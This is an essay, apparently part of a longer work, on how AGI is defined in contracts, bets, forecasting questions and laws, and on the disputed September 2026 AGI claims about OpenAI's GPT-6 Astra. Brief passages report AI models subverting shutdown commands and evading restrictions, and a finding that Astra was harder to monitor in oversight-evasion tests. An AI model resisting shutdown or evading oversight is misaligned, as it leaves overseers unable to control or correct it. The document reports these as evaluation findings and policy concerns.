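In February 2026 a second contract seemed to depend on AGI. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report that Amazon might hold back $35 billion of it until OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. GeekWire found in the filings that either a listing or an undisclosed milestone would oblige Amazon to invest the rest. The definition of the milestone is blacked out, so the link to AGI is speculation.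 Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which doesn't rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers payments.

Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement to reassure people about their own arrangement. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026), but they did not include the definition.

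Two months later the clause was gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

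OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract for commercial reasons, not because of an argument about machine intelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break the contract. In the new deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI. So when Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement could no longer affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

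### Musk's request for a ruling

In February 2024, Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in a California state court and asked the court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that GPT-4 was an AGI algorithm and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate applicants, and it got 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The words in brackets do his case no good. None of this evidence addressed the definition in the licence either, since passing the bar exam is not the same as outperforming lawyers at their work. (Hendrycks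 and colleagues later gave GPT-4 27 points out of 100.)

Musk acknowledged that OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding whether the company had achieved AGI. But he argued that it could no longer decide independently, because after the old board fired Altman in November 2023, Altman had hand-picked new members who lacked expertise in AI. Musk therefore asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", as quoted in Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

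A judge might well have declined to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. When a contract leaves a decision to one party, American courts usually ask whether that party decided in good faith, rather than making the decision themselves. Musk was also not a party to the licence. A sympathetic court could have told the board to consider the question honestly without ruling on GPT-4 itself.

The case never got that far. Musk refiled it in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The trial, in spring 2026, was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the dangers of AGI in detail, The Information reported. On 18 May the jury took about two hours to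 find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not consider Musk's allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Musk vowed to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. By late 2026 no court had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and because the verdict covered only the deadline, winning the appeal would not produce a ruling either.

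### Bets with long rules

People who bet on AI have usually been more careful than the two companies were. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with each staking $10,000 for charity. They agreed in advance on most of what Turing had left open. Three judges each hold typed conversations with the machine and with three people. Each conversation lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine must do at least as well as two of the three people.

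These rules have already prevented one dispute. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, but Kurzweil could not claim the money because their interrogators had chatted for only five minutes, less than the bet requires. Kurzweil and Kapor can settle the bet without agreeing on what a pass would show, since Kapor could lose and still deny that the machine understands anything.

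Gary Marcus made a broader bet in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. AGI Society reports that both men regarded eight successes as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person, or at least a professional, can do:

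- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn a new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Because Brundage needs eight, he cannot win without at least one of these three. The bet may therefore depend on someone's opinion of a novel, the kind of judgement a list of tasks is supposed to avoid.

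The Nobel task could also be disputed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so Brundage could say that the result is plainly of that calibre, while Marcus could say that they had meant a discovery about the natural world. AGI Society adds that what several systems achieve together may be beyond any one of them, which matters if the tasks are supposed to show generality.

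### A question that a perfect student would fail

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. One of its best-known questions, open since 2020, asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. A single system must do all of the following:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and sound and are trying to catch it out.
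2. Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions, given a suitable robot body.
3. Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice benchmark, and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, with only one attempt at each.

Errors in the benchmark, called MMLU, complicate the third condition, which looks like the easiest to check because anyone can mark the answers against the key. MMLU covers 57 subjects. Researchers who rechecked a sample of it in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some of those questions were unclear, and others had the wrong answer marked as right.

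If the answer key were wrong for a third of the virology questions, a system that knew virology perfectly would score about 67% and miss the required 75%, even if it met every other requirement. A weaker system that had memorised the faulty key during training could pass. Forecasters who had predicted a late date would point to the written rule, while those who had predicted an early one would say that nobody meant to penalise correct answers. Metaculus could correct the key, but its staff would then be using their own judgement to settle the question after seeing the system's score.

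Metaculus's single-system rule, which excludes several specialised programs stitched together, is also open to argument. If a language model reads the Ferrari instructions and passes them to a separate model that controls the robot's hands, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the two count as one system.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a shorter rule. Its main AGI market pays out on the year in which an AI system first becomes capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, and it lists the Kurzweil and Kapor rules as one guide to such a test. The system need not take the test that year. If somebody first runs the full test in 2028 and a model released in 2026 passes it, the right answer is 2026 or earlier. If nobody runs the 24 hours of interviews, somebody has to judge what the result would have been.

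A prediction market can be settled without tests if the question is only whether a company has announced AGI, but real announcements can be ambiguous. OpenAI's president, Brockman, said of the company's product, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Traders could dispute whether his personal opinion counts as a company announcement.

Even so, the bettors and forecasters defined their terms better than Microsoft and OpenAI did. Both sides of a bet want clear rules from the start because a bet is useless without a result. The two companies wanted a partnership, and a vague clause about a distant event let them sign one in 2019.

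### What lawmakers regulate instead

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not define AGI. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Among other duties, their makers must document how they built each model and publish a summary of its training data. This threshold is far below any serious definition of AGI, so regulators can apply these duties to a model without deciding whether it matches a human.

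"Significant generality" is as vague as the language in OpenAI's charter, so in 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training exceeded that threshold, because it does one narrow job.

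The most powerful of these models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. The Act therefore uses the amount of computation to identify likely cases and the definition to correct mistakes. American states took a similar approach to death, putting the criterion in the statute and leaving the tests to doctors.

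Engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training on 16 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line, and training on 17 trillion comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. Users would be very unlikely to notice a difference. The line also becomes a weaker guide to a model's ability as training methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations.

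In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to define superintelligence itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. A person who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

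Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence while preparing their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, it defined superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

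The earlier wording is close to a common definition of AGI. If that month's announcements of AGI were true, the bill would have banned a product already on sale. The later wording is harder to meet, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the domains are, how many count as "most", and which humans the system exceeds. A defendant would have good reason to raise these questions, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

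A system also counts as superintelligent under the bill if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which nobody can safely test directly.

Besides those definitions, the bill lists "precursor" traits and would outlaw systems that have them. The sponsors have not set out that list in their statements, but they have named several capabilities that worry them. Casar said the bill would immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

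Capabilities like these are easier to test than superintelligence. An evaluator can give a model a task in a sealed environment, order it to shut down halfway through, and see whether it complies. This test requires no theory of intelligence, and its result bears directly on the danger the lawmakers have in mind. Helen Toner similarly recommends that people name the change they are worried about.

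The drawback is that today's AI may already have some of the traits the bill would ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI now in use has the banned traits, by the sponsors' own account. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. This overlap is a serious flaw if the law is meant to stop a future superintelligence and leave today's products alone. But the sponsors also want to pause advanced AI now, so they may intend the ban to cover today's systems. The bill has not become law, and it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

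### When a stand-in is good enough

How precise a rule needs to be depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A crude number is tolerable for the European threshold, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it writes some extra reports and can ask the Commission to reconsider. If a criminal ban covers a harmless model, somebody may go to prison, so lawmakers need a trigger that is both clear and closely tied to the danger. A computing threshold is clear but only loosely tied to danger. The phrase "exceeds human performance across most domains" may be more closely tied to it, but is not clear.

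An AI developer can influence almost any number that stands in for AGI in a contract or law, whereas an insurer cannot change the wind speed. The developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and make the model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. It can also train for a benchmark, or move revenue from one year to the next. A definition of AGI itself is harder to game, but it gives more power to whoever interprets it, which is why Microsoft wanted a panel.

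The end of 2030 is a very reliable trigger for ending payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, because neither company can change when it arrives. They could use a date because by 2026 they cared more about predictable income than about who would own AGI. Lawmakers who are worried about what AI systems can do don't have this option, since a date doesn't indicate how capable the systems are.

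## The AGI claims of September 2026

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both linked the arrival of AGI to one model, GPT-6 Astra. Anyone could therefore judge the same system by criteria, expert opinion and practical effects, and see whether all three led to the same conclusion. By December they had not. Astra had an almost perfect score on one well-known test and no result on many others. Most of the outside experts reporters quoted rejected or doubted the claim, and three months was too short for Astra's effects on the economy to show.

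Some commentators had already said in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI. Later that year, people expected so much of GPT-5 that, according to Marcus, a huge number of them found it a major letdown.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September, at first to a limited group of organisations. Brockman talked about AGI at the press briefing, in an interview published the next day, and when he reshared Huang's post, but he did not make the same claim each time.

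| Brockman's words | Occasion | What they commit him to |
|---|---|---|
| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Launch | His own belief |
| "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | Launch | That other people could reasonably believe it |
| "I think it might be about this model" | Launch | A guess at which model people will name in a few years |
| "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold" | Interview | A forecast of what most people will accept |
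| "We're now moving into the AGI era" | Resharing Huang | Rather little, since moving into an era can take years |

The AGI Society cites the interview for the first of these remarks, but the transcript in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* does not contain it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports it among Brockman's launch remarks.

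Brockman was less definite in the interview, which Stratechery recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses the threshold could be the previous one, Astra or the next one. People at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but, he said, "it hasn't played out like that at all". His forecast about most people's threshold is the easiest of his statements to check, because a poll could test it.

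Brockman had come closer to defining AGI in the spring. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His emphasis in September on Astra's ability to operate a computer fits this description, so his claim probably had more substance than the launch remarks suggest.

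Axios reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI, which is a different claim from saying that Astra is AGI. OpenAI also has unreleased models, and if his belief rested partly on them, nobody outside the company could test it.

Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on Sunday 6 September. He congratulated OpenAI on Astra, which was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and promised 400,000 more processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

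It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and both times, according to TechSpot, he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. The first declaration came with a test based on a billion-dollar company, but according to Fortune (2026), Lex Fridman had proposed the test and few AI researchers accept it. Huang gave no test in September.

Investors seem to have learned little from the second declaration. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why investors didn't care. Their indifference is weak evidence about Astra, because share prices already reflected what they expected AI to earn and the model had already been public for three days.

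### Marcus's two replies

Marcus answered Brockman and Huang separately. His first reply, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), came on launch day and was friendlier than his reputation would suggest. He called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was pleased that it seemed to build symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a program can reason with. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models.

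The evidence came from the notes Astra kept while it played the ARC-AGI-3 games. It recorded positions, lengths and planned moves in a shorthand it had invented. In one setup where it could also write code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. People who think the process behind behaviour matters as much as the behaviour have some reason to take this evidence seriously.

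But Marcus did not know how robust the ability was, which he considered the key question. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that only enthusiasts, not sceptics, had been able to try the model before its release. He called his reply very tentative.

His answer to Huang was sharper. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that, besides the remark about corporate fiat, he objected that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters". He went back to the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, which requires success at eight, and judged that Astra met only one or two. On 3 September he had written that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

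### The tests Astra took and the tests it did not

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published the most systematic check of the claims. The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so it collected tests that researchers had proposed over several decades and looked for published results from Astra. The table covers four of these tests and the ten-domain score from Hendrycks and colleagues.

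| Proposed test | What it asks of a system | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | To converse like a person | None from Astra itself, only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | To create something its designers cannot account for through its design | None from Astra itself, only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | To work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
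| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | To do eight of ten | One or two, by Marcus's count |
| Ten cognitive domains | To score 100 out of 100 | Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

Astra would probably pass a test that GPT-4.5 passed, but this is an inference. GPT-4.5 passed only with the right instructions, so a newer model with different default behavior could do worse until someone found a suitable prompt.

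The Lovelace Test suits older programs better than language models. When programmers wrote all the rules, a result they could not explain would have been remarkable. Nobody can trace a sentence from a large language model back to a decision by its designers, so even a poor model might pass. If the designers only have to explain in general terms how training produces such sentences, perhaps no model would pass.

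Several other proposals on the Society's list require a body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it must pass any test that somebody can build from the objects in a room. Astra is software, so it could take these tests only through a robot, and people would argue about how much of the result was due to Astra. A critic who requires physical skill can count the missing results against the claim, while Brockman can ignore them because he was talking about work on a computer.

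The results OpenAI did publish are very uneven:

- 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

These percentages aren't on the same scale, and a typical person would score near zero on some of the tests. But they are relevant to what Brockman said in the spring. A model that fails more than a quarter of the tasks in a computer-use test is not obviously able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, unless people would fail those tasks too.

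### Two scores on one test

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result was the main evidence for the claim. ARC Prize tested the model in two harnesses, at six settings of reasoning effort in each. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

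| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are the best in each column and come from different settings. With the setting held constant, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. It added more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little reasoning to preserve. Some of the gain therefore probably came from keeping the conversation in order.

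With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference. This suggests that Astra could work out the games quite easily and that its trouble in the standard harness was mostly remembering what it had worked out.

The best argument for the 62.7% score is that the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. It supplies everything a player needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them that way. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence too. Live Science reported that many researchers complained that Astra's top score relied on a proprietary layer that rival developers could not use. The testers also cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. On launch day, Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the test, which made it hard to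 say how far ahead Astra was.

The first argument for the 99.9% score is that the human players remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter also uses features that OpenAI built for managing long tasks, so it is closer to how the company means the model to work. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Across all the runs, it was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

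The standard score is better for ranking companies' models. The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer, but still not perfect, because Astra could take notes in either harness and the human players had no scratch pad. So the 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can match people at these games.

Astra was also as efficient as people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. That prediction was wrong, and because it was made in advance, Astra deserves more credit for beating it than for passing a test chosen afterwards.

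ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn "as efficiently as a human". Astra is more efficient than a person if efficiency is measured in moves, but probably less efficient if it is measured in energy. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses, and estimated that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra's cheapest run through the test games cost $17,332.

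The harness dispute also bears on whether AGI must keep learning. Ben Thompson, interviewing Brockman for Stratechery, suggested that continuous learning might separate AGI from current models. Brockman answered that whether a system stores memories in its own network or on a scratchpad is a detail, so long as it can learn from its user and adapt. The detail mattered on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra reached at most 62.7% with notes alone. The games are also short, so neither score shows whether Astra could learn a job over several months. GPT-5 had scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

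OpenAI's announcement included a statement from Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But the foundation declined to call Astra AGI. It said that Astra had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, and that future tests might cover open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

### Who agreed

| Who | Did they accept the claim? | What they thought missing, or why they accepted it |
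|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Yes, as a personal view | Stressed the ability to use a computer |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Yes | Gave no criteria |
| Forrester's analysts | Yes, at the lowest of four stages | Can work under close supervision in one domain |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not claim it | Problems without fixed rules and goals |
| Gary Marcus | No | Robustness on open-ended tasks |
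| Toby Walsh | Doubted it | Simple things a child can do |
| Rebecca Johnson | No, on the public evidence | A stable definition to measure against |

The two people who made the claim most prominently had a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells AI chips, and OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not show that Brockman was insincere.

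On a podcast shortly before the launch, Altman, his chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but said declaring it would have no significance.

Walsh and Marcus named failures they expected to see, so evidence could prove them wrong. Johnson objected on conceptual grounds. She said that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. She called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". If she is right that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by, nobody can establish that Astra *isn't* AGI either, so her argument supports withholding a verdict better than it supports a negative one.

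The table lists people who wrote posts or whom reporters chose to call, so it is not a survey of the field. It does show that the sceptics differed in what would persuade them. Better performance on messy tasks, for example, might persuade Marcus but not Johnson.

Ordinary users on the forum Hacker News also disagreed. One, intenex, was ready to call Astra AGI if it really was so much better than Anthropic's Fable, while another dismissed the benchmarks as "harnessmaxxing".

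### What three months could show

The most striking achievements of the autumn were in mathematics. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

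The Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model, and Astra only helped to check it. The Riemann proof came from another company's model working with a mathematician. Astra's own record was more modest, though still impressive. It had helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI said it had helped to solve long-standing open problems.

The AGI Society's warning against combining the results of several systems applies to both sides. An unreleased internal model might be very good at proofs and very bad at bookkeeping, but critics cannot use Astra's failures to show what that model cannot do.

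The proofs also come from a field where a machine can check its own work, and Marcus expected the models to do well there, so they are weaker evidence of breadth than of depth. But the comparison with Deep Blue is limited, because Claude and Astra write prose and code as well. Supporters of the claim can also point out that the February *Nature* article did not require revolutionary discoveries for general intelligence.

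Epoch AI found Astra much less impressive when it tried the model on its own staff's everyday work. OpenAI's launch demonstrations had looked better. In one video, Astra formatted a contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. In OpenAI's announcement, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, said that Astra approached legal work like a discerning lawyer. But readers can learn little about how often a model fails from demonstrations that a company has chosen to publish.

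Brockman described one effect inside OpenAI that does suggest greater generality. During the year, staff had written instructions to teach the models how the company does things. Some of those instructions now made Astra's work worse, because it found better approaches without them. The evidence would be stronger if another company reported the same effect.

Even in December, nobody could yet apply the economic tests properly. Businesses had only had access to Astra for three months, far too little time to produce the growth that Nadella asked for. Anyone judging by consequences had to say "not yet" in September, and would have had to say the same of any new model.

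Astra had practical consequences, but they followed from a judgement about its cyber capabilities and did not require anyone to decide whether it was AGI. It was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also found that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

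### After the announcements

Brockman reshared Huang's post within days and repeated the claim in softer words. He wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". This wording makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because if a critic finds a serious fault in Astra, the era might still begin with the next model.

Nobody was obliged to rule on the claim, because OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their expert panel in April and Musk's lawsuit was about GPT-4. The AGI Society could examine the evidence but had no authority over either company.

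GPT-6 Astra was soon out of date. Live Science reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had two new models. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Ethan Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. A panel that began studying GPT-6 Astra in September would have been reporting on a model OpenAI had already replaced.

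Some observers cared more about other milestones. Siegler, a technology writer, doubted that people would look back on the launch as the moment AGI arrived. He was more interested in OpenAI's statement that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. He wrote that this process, if it accelerates, is arguably far more important than an AGI declaration. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. The boundary of "all remote work" is also vague, but an employer would know what to look for.
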